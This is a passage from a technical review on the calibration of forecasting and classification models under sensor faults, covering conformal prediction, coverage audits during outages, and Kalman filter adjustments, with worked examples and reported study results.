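The most direct evidence on sensors comes from radiation detectors. When two particles arrive close together, their electrical pulses overlap, and a classifier has to decide whether a trace contains one pulse or two. In *Reconstruction Fidelity and Confidence Reliability in Overlapped Radiation-Detector Pulse Analysis*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a neural network that was right 99% of the time on clean traces and tested it on traces with added noise, a constant offset or both. Each test used 224,000 traces, half of them with two pulses. The researchers made the double pulses by shifting, scaling and adding measured single pulses, so the correct answer was always known.

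The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the scale of the normalized trace, and the offset was a random value between −0.10 and 0.10 for each trace. The mild combination used smaller values, and the strong combination used larger ones. The last column of the table is the sum of the accuracy and the calibration error, which equals the average confidence if the network was overconfident at every confidence level and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

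| Corruption | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71% | 0.26 | 97% |
| Offset | 58% | 0.40 | 98% |
| Both, mild | 66% | 0.32 | 97% |
| Both, medium | 56% | 0.42 | 98% |
| Both, strong | 53% | 0.45 | 98% |

The network's stated confidence was probably about the same as on clean traces, but under strong corruption its answers were hardly more accurate than a coin toss. The offset, a bias fault, did more harm than the noise. Under the medium combination, 44% of the answers given with at least 85% confidence were wrong, compared with 0.5% on clean traces.

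The log loss averaged 4.54 over the five conditions, while forecasting 50% every time would have given 0.69. Temperature scaling with a constant fitted to clean data raised the loss slightly, to 4.67. When Hong and colleagues fitted the constant to traces with the medium corruption, the loss fell to 0.64 and the calibration error to 0.11, without any change in the network's answers. As with the noisy clinical predictors, the damaged readings still contained some information, and the unadjusted confidence made the forecast worse than a constant 50%. However, the correction requires labeled examples of the fault, which an operator rarely has when the fault is new.

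The researchers describe these as stress tests, not as a model of how a real detector ages. They also planned a test that multiplied the traces by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, but report no calibration results for it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders on satellite images. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on its output to recognize land use and similar categories in four datasets. They then added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Only the noise is clearly a sensor fault, but clouds and blur also change the image without changing what is on the ground.

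The table gives averages over the 16 encoders, with implied confidence worked out as before.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Clouds, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Clouds, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, level 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

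Confidence fell in these tests, but much more slowly than accuracy. Under sensor noise, it seems to have stopped falling between levels 3 and 5, even though accuracy dropped by almost half.

Calibration on clean images was almost no help in choosing an encoder for corrupted ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clean images and again under level 3 clouds, and the rank correlation was only 0.07. The best encoder also depended on the corruption. Swin-Tiny, a network trained on everyday photographs, had the lowest calibration error of the 16 under level 3 clouds, at 0.09. Its error was also 0.09 under level 3 motion blur, but that was a middling result there, and the best encoder's error was 0.04.

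The encoders trained on satellite images were as accurate and as well calibrated as the others on clean data, but more overconfident on corrupted data. Under level 3 clouds, their average calibration error was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the others. This may be because their internal representations changed less when the image got worse. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the encoders trained on photographs. If the representation hardly changes, the classifier that uses it receives little information that would lower its confidence. This would be a practical example of the theoretical point that a measure of uncertainty can respond only to the information it receives. But the evidence is correlational, and Panopticon, an encoder designed to work with any satellite sensor, was a clear exception because it had a stable representation and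 made few overconfident errors.

Ensembles helped much less here than in the work of Ovadia and colleagues. Under level 3 clouds, they reduced the average calibration error by about 0.02, from 0.33. This is probably because the five members shared one encoder and differed only in the linear classifier, so their predictions could differ little. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks, and they too found that methods limited to the last layer were hardly better than an ordinary network. The satellite result is therefore weak evidence against full ensembles.

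Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved the calibration error under severe clouds but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the images are corrupted.

Many developers would not notice these problems. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that introduce models for satellite and other geospatial data, and none reported a measure of calibration. Every use of the word "calibration" referred to adjusting the sensor.

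### Why the results seem to disagree

In the gyroscope study by De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues, learned uncertainty rose as the faults became more severe, both in the stated noise variances and in the disagreement among networks. This is compatible with the satellite results, where confidence fell but the models were still badly overconfident. Uncertainty can rise enough to trigger an alarm while the intervals are still too narrow to contain the true value at the stated rate.

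The gyroscope results support the alarm more than the interval. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues found that the calibration of the stated variances was inconsistent across levels of corruption. They also analyzed the variances and the disagreement separately, so they did not test whether a forecast interval combining the two would have good coverage.

The type of model also matters. The gyroscope network receives readings from three instruments, so a fault in one creates a conflict with the others. The pulse classifier receives a single trace and has nothing to compare it with. A constant offset should be easy to recognize if the trace includes a stretch with no pulse, but training a network only on traces without offsets does not reward it for learning to do so.

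Mild corruption can reduce accuracy more than severe corruption. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that answer questions from text, sound, and images or video, using 273 human-checked examples. They corrupted each kind of input but left it recognizable. Heavy visual noise reduced accuracy by as much as 16 percentage points, while low resolution had almost no effect. Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse with mildly corrupted text than with heavily corrupted text. Perhaps the models relied on text that was readable but wrong and ignored text that was obviously ruined, although the researchers caution that the result does not identify the cause. If so, this would fit the concern that a plausible wrong reading is more dangerous than an absurd one. The study mainly measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models became less sure of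 their answers.

The choice of fault probably explains more of the disagreement than any of this. Most of the evidence concerns faults such as noise and blur, which produce unusual inputs that at least some models can recognize. The detector experiment, the clinical simulations and the gyroscope study cover bias. Only the clinical simulations cover scaling, and only up to a factor of two.

Stuck sensors did the most harm in the point-error benchmark of Brandt and colleagues, but among the experiments on stated confidence, only the gyroscope study includes them. In that study, the star trackers froze but the gyroscope did not. The equation that Luijken and colleagues use can represent a stuck sensor if θ and the noise are both set to zero, but the lowest θ in their simulations is 0.5.

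These experiments also provide little evidence about the width of prediction intervals for forecasts of quantities, because all but the gyroscope study concern classes or yes-or-no events. The benchmarks that tested the time-series foundation models Chronos and Chronos-2 under injected faults scored only their point forecasts. Good calibration on clean series would not be enough to show that such models stay calibrated under faults, since Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relationship between calibration on clean data and calibration under clouds.

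## Records of real outages: checking calibration on the affected inputs

An operator can use records of past forecasts to check whether the stated confidence was right, but the usual measure, coverage over all forecasts, barely changes when a fault affects few of them. Suppose 2% of forecasts rest on faulty inputs and their 90% intervals contain the outcome only 30% of the time. If all the other forecasts are calibrated, pooled coverage is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30% = 88.8%, a shortfall of 1.2 points that few people would investigate. Even if the intervals missed every outcome during faults, pooled coverage would be 88.2%.

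The order of the misses is more informative than their number. If the faults in this example are long and the misses are otherwise independent, an interval misses 10.4% of the time after a hit but 17.5% after a miss. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) criticized testing only overall coverage and proposed also testing whether misses cluster. Such a test works without a record of which sensors were faulty. But misses also cluster when weather or traffic is hard to predict for days at a time, so a cluster is a reason to look for a fault, not proof of one.

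### Coverage by length of outage

An operator who knows when a sensor was out can check calibration more directly by computing coverage separately for those periods. Huang and Chang (2026) did this in *When Sensors Fail*, using public traffic and air-quality records. They grouped forecasts by how many readings in a row were missing when each forecast was made. Their model was a GRU network that used the last 12 time steps to forecast the next 12. Its 90% intervals came from split conformal prediction, scaled by the network's uncertainty estimate. In a long gap, more than 12 readings were missing (over an hour of traffic data or over half a day of air-quality data), so the network had no recent readings from that sensor.

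| Record | Coverage, all forecasts | Coverage after long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, freeway speeds in Los Angeles | 0.893 | 0.864 |
| AQI-36, air pollution | 0.918 | 0.575 |
| AQI-437, air pollution | 0.919 | 0.793 |

After long gaps, the air-quality intervals missed 42.5% of outcomes in AQI-36 and 20.7% in AQI-437, even though they look slightly too wide when judged by pooled coverage. The two records share stations, so the two results aren't independent. Huang and Chang give no interval widths for these groups, so it is unclear whether the network widened its intervals too little or not at all.

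The outages in these records are all missing readings. This audit would count a sensor stuck at a plausible value as working, so the table doesn't measure how stuck or biased sensors affect coverage.

In practice the two problems overlap. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) reports that in a widely used set of traffic benchmarks, communication failures can appear as false zeros and other faults as high or constant readings. Huang and Chang treated zeros as missing in the Los Angeles data but kept them in a San Diego record of traffic flow, because an empty road has zero flow. Software can also turn a missing reading into a wrong one. Shabanpour and colleagues describe the standard fallback of filling the gap with a statistic from the training data, typically the sensor's average. If a model treats this number as a reading, the effect is the same as having a sensor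 stuck at its mean, a fault that reduced coverage from 90% to 54% in the Gaussian example.

### When the outcome is missing too

The same sensor often supplies both the input and the outcome, so an outage can remove both. In the Los Angeles record, the model issued 1,618,824 forecasts after long gaps, but Huang and Chang could score only 123,099 of them, or 7.6%.

Let v be the share of forecasts with a known outcome, c the coverage among them, and u the unknown coverage among the rest. Coverage over all the forecasts is then

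vc + (1 − v)u.

Because u can be anything from 0 to 1, overall coverage can be anything from vc to vc + (1 − v). With v = 0.076 and c = 0.864, it could be anywhere from 6.6% to 99.0%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't narrow with more data if the same share of outcomes is missing, because its width is always 1 − v. If the operator could score 95% of the forecasts, the range would be five percentage points wide.

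The extremes are unlikely, but the measured 86.4% is probably too high for the whole group. Huang and Chang could score a forecast only if the sensor came back within the hour being forecast. Most of the unscored forecasts came from the middle of longer outages, when the target was further from any real reading. For overall coverage to reach 90%, the unscored intervals would need 90.3% coverage, which is higher than the coverage of the scored ones.

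Outages may also be more common in certain conditions. Sunesh, Ma and Nilol (2026), in *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data*, tried to predict which of 147 traffic detectors in Seattle would be missing at the next time step. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen missing reading as more likely to be missing than one that arrived, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from simple features of the observed data scored 0.685, and predictions from an estimate of the underlying state of traffic scored 0.784. Outages therefore seem to depend on traffic, and coverage in normal traffic may be a poor guide to coverage during outages. But the researchers inferred the state of traffic from readings that did arrive, so this doesn't prove that outages depend on the missing values themselves. Adding a model of the outages also reduced the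 error in reconstructed speeds only slightly, from 4.26 to 4.18 miles per hour.

Even these errors come from working detectors. Sunesh and colleagues hid known readings and left naturally missing ones unscored, because nobody knew their true values. Shabanpour and colleagues scored only detectors that never failed, for a similar reason. Both are sensible ways to compare models, but neither can measure accuracy at a detector that has actually failed.

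People can sometimes recover a missing outcome later. The flood that followed Hurricane Helene in September 2024 destroyed the gauge on the Nolichucky River at Embreeville, Tennessee. USGS (2024) sent teams to work out the peak level by surveying high-water marks, the traces a flood leaves on banks and buildings. These marks can show whether a forecast of the peak was right, though they can't replace the lost hourly record. They are especially valuable because the missing outcome was extreme.

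### Other errors that cancel

Grouping by sensor state removes one kind of averaging, but errors can still cancel within each group. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares three measures of calibration error that allow different amounts of cancellation. They use predicted quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should fall below 90% of the time. For a quantile level τ and a forecast h steps ahead, let r(h) be the share of outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile, minus τ. With H steps, the measures are:

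- Pooled error, |(1/H) Σ r(h)|, which averages over the steps first and then takes the absolute value.
- Per-horizon error, (1/H) Σ |r(h)|, which takes the absolute value at each step and then averages.
- Quantile-conditioned error, which also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile and takes the absolute error at each value before averaging.

The study averages each measure over nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%. Suppose 98% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile one step ahead and 82% do so two steps ahead. At that level, the pooled error is zero, but the per-horizon error is 8 points. The absolute value of an average cannot exceed the average of the absolute values, so the pooled error is never larger than the per-horizon error, which is never larger than the quantile-conditioned error.

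In real forecasts by 14 foundation models on 55 datasets, the per-horizon error was larger than the pooled error in 98% of cases, by 40% on average. In the most striking example, Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled error of 0.008 and a per-horizon error of 0.098. The pooled error was lower because errors of up to 38 points at different times of day canceled out. Someone planning a trip for a particular hour would still have faced the full error for that hour.

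The same model's air pollution forecasts had a per-horizon error of only 0.032, but averaging high and low forecasts together hid that the high ones were too high. When the model predicted a pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, compared with only 2% when it predicted the cleanest air. Forecasts tend to be too extreme in this way when a model's inputs are noisier than in training, as in the clinical simulations by Luijken and colleagues, although nothing in the pollution study suggests that faulty sensors were the cause here.

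A correction that treats all forecasts alike can't fix errors of this kind. It can eliminate the pooled error, but the study proves that the per-horizon error will still be at least half the original difference between the two errors. On the hourly Seattle data, such a correction raised the per-horizon error on later forecasts from 0.105 to 0.117.

None of the three measures uses the state of the sensor, so even the quantile-conditioned error can miss a fault. In the Gaussian example, a sensor stuck at 2 always gives a forecast centered on 1.6. The quantile-conditioned error would group these forecasts with forecasts from healthy sensors that have the same center. If the healthy ones far outnumber the faulty ones, the fault again has little effect on the measured error.

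Errors can also cancel across sites and outcomes. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied predictions of death in intensive care, where hospitals record different measurements for different patients. Missing values often reflect how a hospital provides care rather than a broken instrument. The method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. The researchers set the limits separately for patients with and without one chosen measurement. In a logistic regression tested on American hospitals, this reduced the coverage error in the worse of the two groups by 1.9 percentage points. When they averaged the errors computed within each hospital, the improvement was only about 0.5 points, mostly because too much coverage at some hospitals had offset too little at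 others in the first calculation.

Coverage differed far more between outcomes. With a tree-based model, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could meet its overall target while missing most deaths. A flood warning system could fail in the same way, with good coverage during outages on dry days but almost none during outages in floods.

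### A check that operators can run

The following procedure deals with these problems as far as the available data allow.

1. When the system issues a forecast, record the state of each sensor it uses: working, missing or suspect, and for how long. Use only what is known at that moment.
2. Keep every forecast with its interval, its horizon and, if it arrives, the outcome. Report how many forecasts have no outcome, and compute the range that this leaves for coverage.
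3. After diagnosing a fault, label the affected forecasts by type, such as stuck or biased. Score each type separately against an independent reference, and do the same for healthy periods.
4. Report the average interval width next to coverage, and the interval score if possible.
5. Score the base-rate forecast on exactly the same cases.
6. Before drawing a conclusion, work out how many separate outages the comparison needs.

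The label from step 1 can differ from the diagnosis in step 3. *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007) describes a California traffic system that collected data from about 22,000 detectors in the road. The system judged each detector on a whole day of readings, using signs such as too many zeros or too little variation. Because this test couldn't run in real time, the system treated a detector as bad today if it had been bad yesterday. On the first day of a fault, the detector would therefore still be labelled "good" when the forecast was issued. Coverage grouped by the later diagnosis measures how much damage the fault did, and coverage grouped by the original label measures whether the system responded adequately to known problems.

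Step 3 requires an independent reference because forecasts can match a faulty sensor's readings even when both are wrong. If a thermometer sticks at 2 °C and a model forecasts its next reading, an interval around 2 °C will contain every reading until someone repairs the thermometer. Measured coverage will be 100% whatever the actual temperature, and a method that adjusts interval width as outcomes arrive would adjust the width incorrectly. *Air Sensor Collocation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, recommends periodic checks of air sensors and describes running a sensor beside a reference monitor. An operator with only a few reference instruments could assign them to stations at random, so that the stations with known outcomes aren't just the ones that rarely fail.

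Coverage is hard to interpret without the width of the prediction sets, because widening them easily raises it. You et al. raised coverage of deaths from 16.1% to 90.8% by setting separate limits by predicted risk and outcome, but the resulting sets contained both survival and death for 63.7% of patients. Those sets can't be wrong, but they don't help a doctor tell the two outcomes apart.

The healthy periods in step 3 matter because some models are overconfident even without a sensor fault. On daily traffic data from Seattle with no injected fault, the 90% intervals of the foundation model Chronos-2 covered only 77% of outcomes. Coverage of 75% during outages would then be little evidence that the outages hurt calibration. If the 90% interval of the base-rate forecast covers only 70% of outcomes during outages, sensors are probably failing in unusual conditions, and the long-run distribution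 is the wrong fallback.

### How many outages are enough

Huang and Chang also used a sequential audit to check whether the coverage deficits were more than chance. An operator can consult this kind of audit after every new measurement without invalidating the result. At each time step, it counts the outcomes that arrived and the intervals that contained them. It then bounds the expected value of each total and divides the second by the first to get a range for coverage. The audit supports undercoverage if the whole range is below the target, and adequate coverage if none of it is.

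The paper reports 30 of these audits, covering five records, three lengths of outage and two target levels. Twenty-six were inconclusive and four had no scorable data, so none confirmed a deficit, even in AQI-36. The method is very cautious because it allows for the possibility that all sensors and forecast horizons succeed or fail together. A fall to 57.5% is large enough that it probably reflects a real problem, but the paper doesn't state how many separate outages the figure is based on.

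A simpler calculation gives an idea of the data required. Suppose an operator wants to find out whether 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes during a certain fault. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the deficit. If the forecasts are independent, the usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

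The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the two probabilities. It would take about 250 forecasts to detect a drop to 85% and about eight to detect a drop to 57.5%.

Forecasts from the same outage are not independent, because they share the same missing or wrong readings. If each outage provides m scored forecasts and the correlation between their hits and misses is ρ, the required number of scored forecasts is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 24 forecasts per outage and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 12.5, and the operator needs about 860 scored forecasts from 36 outages. If only 7.6% of forecasts have a known outcome, the system has to issue about 11,000 to get that many. When counting outages, a communications failure that takes out 50 sensors at once is closer to one outage than to 50.

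Splitting the data further increases the calibration error that arises by chance. In the study of foundation models, conditioning on the predicted quantile added 0.063 to the average calibration error for datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, but chance accounted for 0.043 of that. With at least 1,000 windows, it added 0.035, of which chance accounted for 0.011. An operator with few outages should choose one or two comparisons in advance instead of searching every combination of fault, horizon and predicted value.

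A single sensor that has two long outages a year would take 18 years to provide 36 of them. A network of 200 such sensors could provide 36 in about a month if they failed independently, so most operators will have to combine sensors of the same type. With this pooling also, a few very bad sensors could still go unnoticed.

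## Tests of methods that widen intervals

An operator who knows that intervals are too narrow during faults must still decide how much to widen them. The right amount depends on how large the errors have become, which a faulty sensor can also hide. Statisticians developed most widening methods for changes in the world, such as a new season or a new population. Several of these methods widen intervals too little, or not at all, when the change is in the instrument.

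### Giving past errors new weights

Split conformal prediction sets an interval's width from past errors, weighting them all equally. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted version for covariate shift. A past case gets a weight of 3 if its inputs are three times as common now as they were then. For a 90% interval, the method adds up the weights from the smallest error to the largest, and the half-width is the error at which the sum reaches 90% of the total. (The exact version also gives the new case a weight.) If forecasts are worse on humid days and humid days have become more common, the large errors from those days get more weight and the interval widens.

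An operator can estimate these weights from the inputs alone. With correct weights, coverage is at least 90% on average, provided that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. A thermometer stuck at 2 °C breaks this condition. The weights then concentrate on past nights with a reading of 2 °C, when the thermometer worked and the forecasts were accurate, so the interval does not widen.

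Choi assumes instead that the sensors still respond in the same way to a given outcome in given weather, though the outcomes themselves may change. The method estimates the change in outcomes that best explains the new readings, then adjusts both the forecasts and the weights. In 200 simulated datasets where the assumption held, its 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes. Covariate weighting covered 84.6% with intervals of the same average length, so the gain came from better placement, not extra width.

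Choi also tested the method on 7,344 hours of air-quality records. The inputs were temperature, humidity and readings from five inexpensive sensors, and the outcome was the carbon monoxide level from a reference analyzer. The table gives coverage, followed by average interval length on a logarithmic scale. The upper limit is about 1.6 times the lower one at a length of 0.50, and 3.6 times at a length of 1.29.

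| Method | Weekdays to weekends | Spring to autumn | Spring 2004 to spring 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 87%, 0.77 | 75%, 0.54 | 44%, 0.37 |
| Covariate weighting | 89%, 0.85 | 73%, 0.51 | 45%, 0.39 |
| Stable-sensor method | 89%, 0.93 | 71%, 0.50 | 49%, 0.48 |
| Calibration on new outcomes | 89%, 0.88 | 90%, 0.86 | 89%, 1.29 |

From spring to autumn, both adjustments made the intervals slightly narrower, although they needed to be about 60% wider. Only calibration on outcomes from the new period came close to the target in all three tests, and the other methods had no access to those outcomes. According to the dataset's documentation, the sensors drifted, but Choi cautions that the failures could also come from weather changes within the four broad weather groups, a poor model or too little overlap between the periods.

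A failing sensor violates the stable-sensor assumption because it changes the reading at a given outcome. Suppose that in Choi's Gaussian example, where the average reading rises by 2, the whole rise comes from a new sensor bias. The stable-sensor method attributes the rise to the outcome and centers its forecasts 2 units too high, so its 90% intervals cover only 12% of outcomes. Covariate weighting leaves the forecasts unchanged, which puts them 1 unit too high, and its intervals cover 59%, so correcting for the wrong kind of change is much worse here than making no correction.

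The correction can also lower coverage when the old and new conditions are identical. In one of Choi's calculations, the sensor's noise has four times the standard deviation of its signal, and the method estimates the new mean and variance of the outcome from 2,000 readings. Coverage is then 84% instead of 90%. More calibration data from the old period can't fix this, because the error comes from the estimated change.

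### Adjusting the width after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no theory of what has changed. It widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. In a simple form, with half-width r and target miss rate α, the update is

new r = r + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η sets the speed. (The original version applies the same kind of update to the nominal miss rate and reads the width from past errors.) With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a miss adds 0.09 to the half-width and a hit subtracts 0.01. The two balance when one forecast in ten is a miss.

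*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. If no error can exceed B, the miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one during a sensor fault. But with B = 5 and η = 0.1, it takes 1,020 forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within five percentage points of the target.

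In the Gaussian example, the healthy sensor's 90% intervals extend 0.74 on either side of the forecast. The sensor then sticks at 2, so every forecast is 1.6. The table shows the average path of the update when a correct outcome follows every forecast.

| Forecasts since the sensor stuck | Half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.77 | 57% |
| 50 | 2.38 | 78% |
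| 100 | 2.71 | 87% |

The intervals miss about 43% of the first 50 outcomes. For hourly forecasts, that is two days of poor coverage. The half-width eventually settles near 2.88, so the interval is about 5.8 wide. A base-rate interval with the same coverage is 3.3 wide. The adaptive interval has to be wider because it is still centered on 1.6.

If someone repairs the sensor after 100 forecasts, the intervals stay too wide for about 200 more, because the half-width falls by only 0.01 per hit. Nearly all of these intervals contain the outcome, which offsets the earlier misses in the long-run average. The method can therefore meet its guarantee exactly even if coverage never reached 90% during the fault. A larger η makes the intervals widen and narrow faster, but it also makes their width fluctuate more while the sensor is healthy.

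### When the outcomes are wrong too

The run above assumes that a separate, working instrument records the outcomes. If the stuck sensor records them instead, the recorded outcome is always 2, and the forecast of 1.6 always appears to be off by 0.4. At first every interval contains the recorded outcome, so the half-width shrinks from 0.74 to about 0.4 in 34 forecasts. Measured coverage then settles at 90%, while true coverage falls from 18% to about 10%.

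Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, studied a different kind of error, in which a hit is reported as a miss or the reverse. A faulty communication link could cause this. They found that random errors make the intervals too wide, and a short calculation explains why. If the true miss rate is m and each report is wrong with probability p, the reported miss rate is

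p + (1 − 2p)m.

The update drives the reported miss rate to α, so the true miss rate m settles at (α − p)/(1 − 2p). With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, m is 5.6%. Once p reaches 0.1, even intervals that never miss have a reported miss rate of at least 10%, so the update keeps widening them. In their test on 10,000 images from 100 classes, the standard method's coverage approached 100%, but its prediction sets grew until they contained nearly every class.

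Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. The simpler one ignores impossible reports, such as a report of a miss when the set contains every possible outcome. This reduced the excess coverage but did not eliminate it. The other also tests the feedback by occasionally issuing a set that contains every possible outcome or none. The correct report for such a set is known in advance, so the system can estimate p. It then replaces each reported e with (e − p)/(1 − 2p), which has the right average. After 50 such tests, coverage on the images stayed close to 90%, and the sets were much smaller than those of the standard method.

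When errors come in long runs, the system can test the feedback periodically and assume that the result holds until the next test. Wang and colleagues tried this on predicting ratings for photographs, with feedback that was wrong half the time. It worked well when the gaps between tests were short compared with the runs. With longer gaps, coverage drifted above the target.

The paper lists "sticky sensor faults" among the problems that this model of long runs captures. That seems right for a fault that flips the reports, but not for a stuck sensor that supplies the outcome. The stuck reading would fall inside a set that contains everything and outside an empty set, so both tests would give the expected report. The system would then treat its feedback as sound and keep shrinking the intervals. Checking the sensor against a reference instrument would expose the fault.

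Some networks have no reference outcomes. For these, *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (Aytin, Demir and colleagues, 2026) estimates each sensor's bias, scaling and noise from the differences among sensors. Adding the same bias to every sensor would leave those differences unchanged, so the method uses one sensor as an anchor and assumes its bias is zero. On synthetic data, the typical error was 1.8 with the best anchor and 10.3 with the worst.

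Their model's 90% intervals covered 89% of outcomes on synthetic data but only 81% on a real network of air-pollution sensors placed side by side. Calibrating the intervals against outcomes simulated from the same model left them almost unchanged, because the simulated outcomes shared the model's mistakes. When the researchers calibrated against a reference instrument instead, coverage was 90%, but the intervals were about four times as wide on average. Their width also varied greatly between runs.

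### Calibration on real or simulated faults

Another approach is to collect errors from faulty periods in advance. An operator with a reliable fault label can calibrate each sensor state separately, which gives working sensors narrow intervals and stuck sensors wide ones. An operator without such a label can add corrupted cases to the calibration data and use a single width for all cases. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed a version of this for classifiers, adding noise of varying strength to held-out data before fitting the calibration.

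The Gaussian example shows the difference between the two approaches. In this table, the stuck sensors freeze at values typical of a healthy sensor, and the target coverage is 90%.

| Calibration data | Interval width | Coverage, healthy | Coverage, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy cases only | 1.47 | 90% | 42% |
| 10% stuck cases | 1.73 | 95% | 48% |
| 50% stuck cases | 3.44 | over 99% | 80% |
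| Stuck cases only | 4.41 | over 99% | 90% |
| Base-rate interval | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |

A single interval width works poorly for both healthy and stuck sensors. When half the calibration cases are corrupted, the intervals are more than twice as wide as necessary for a healthy sensor, but they still cover too few outcomes when the sensor is stuck. They are also wider than the base-rate interval, which ignores the sensor.

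Calibrating separately for each sensor state gives 90% coverage in each, but for a stuck sensor the result is still worse than forecasting the base rate. Coverage also varies among stuck cases, with the same interval covering 97% of outcomes when the sensor sticks at 0 and 73% when it sticks at 2. For a constant bias, the operator should look at the signed errors first. With a bias of 2, the interval must be 4.35 wide if it is centered on the faulty forecast, but only 1.47 wide after subtracting the average error.

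The main obstacle to separate calibration is a shortage of cases. Split conformal prediction needs at least nine past errors to produce a finite 90% interval. With 19 independent errors, the interval's coverage averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

Choi studied a similar trade-off in a simulation with 16 weather conditions and 2,000 new readings. Estimating a separate shift in the outcome for each condition gave better coverage than a shared estimate only when the true shifts differed by more than about 0.19 standard deviations. By the same logic, an operator with few recorded faults may do better by pooling stuck sensors of the same type than by calibrating each one separately.

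Simulated faults avoid the shortage, but they have to resemble the real ones. Calibration on simulated faults worked well in the radiation-detector study by Hong and colleagues, but the tests used the same kinds of noise and offset as the calibration data, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work for other kinds of fault. The texture photographs that Roschewitz and colleagues used are a partial exception, since they often helped without resembling the real shifts.

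### Intervals for missing readings

When an operator detects a faulty reading, they can delete it and treat it as missing. Zaffran and colleagues proposed a conformal method for missing readings in 2023. If a new case lacks a thermometer reading, the method hides the thermometer readings in the calibration cases too, repeats the forecasts and sets the interval's width from the resulting errors. The interval therefore reflects how well the model performs without that thermometer, and the operator doesn't need a record of past thermometer failures.

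The method assumes that if all the inputs were known, knowing that a reading was missing would not help predict the outcome. Gauges that wash away in floods violate this assumption. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such cases in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*. Their software searches for the most damaging patterns of missing values, and it can make a value's absence depend on the outcome. They applied it to a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, removing values from one column of the training data in up to 30% of rows. The table gives average coverage over five runs.

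| Method | Target | Complete data | With missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 95% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Method for missing values | 95% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Split conformal | 80% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Method for missing values | 80% | 81.6% | 73.5% |

The specialized method fell below both targets and was not clearly better than ordinary split conformal prediction. Its coverage varied by two to five percentage points between runs, so the differences between the methods are too small to support a firm conclusion. The drops may overstate the usual damage, since the software chose each pattern by its effect on the test data. The test data had no missing values, so the experiment tested the effect of a damaged historical record, not of a sensor that fails in use. Zhu and colleagues report no interval widths.

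The result is still relevant to sensor networks because a gauge that failed during most past floods would leave the archive with too few complete records of floods. Intervals based on that archive could be too narrow even after someone installed a perfect new gauge.

### Inflation and innovation tests in Kalman filters

Engineers who use Kalman filters have their own ways to widen a forecast. Covariance inflation multiplies the filter's variance by a factor above 1 in every cycle. An innovation test rejects a reading that is too far from the filter's forecast of it.

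Inflating the forecast variance makes a filter more vulnerable to a biased sensor, because the filter gives less weight to its own forecast and more to the next reading. In the earlier example, the filter had a gain of 0.5 and a stated standard deviation of 1 when the sensor developed a bias of 5. If the engineer doubles the forecast variance in every cycle, the stated standard deviation rises to only 1.19, while the gain rises to 0.71. The first faulty reading then moves the estimate by an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Inflation is still a sensible remedy for an overconfident model of how the tracked quantity changes.

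The engineer should instead increase R, the variance the filter assigns to the sensor's noise. Raising R from 2 to 50 when the fault begins reduces the effect of the first faulty reading to 0.19. But if a constant bias persists, the estimate still eventually drifts off by 5. By then the intervals are wider and cover about a third of outcomes, compared with almost none for the original filter.

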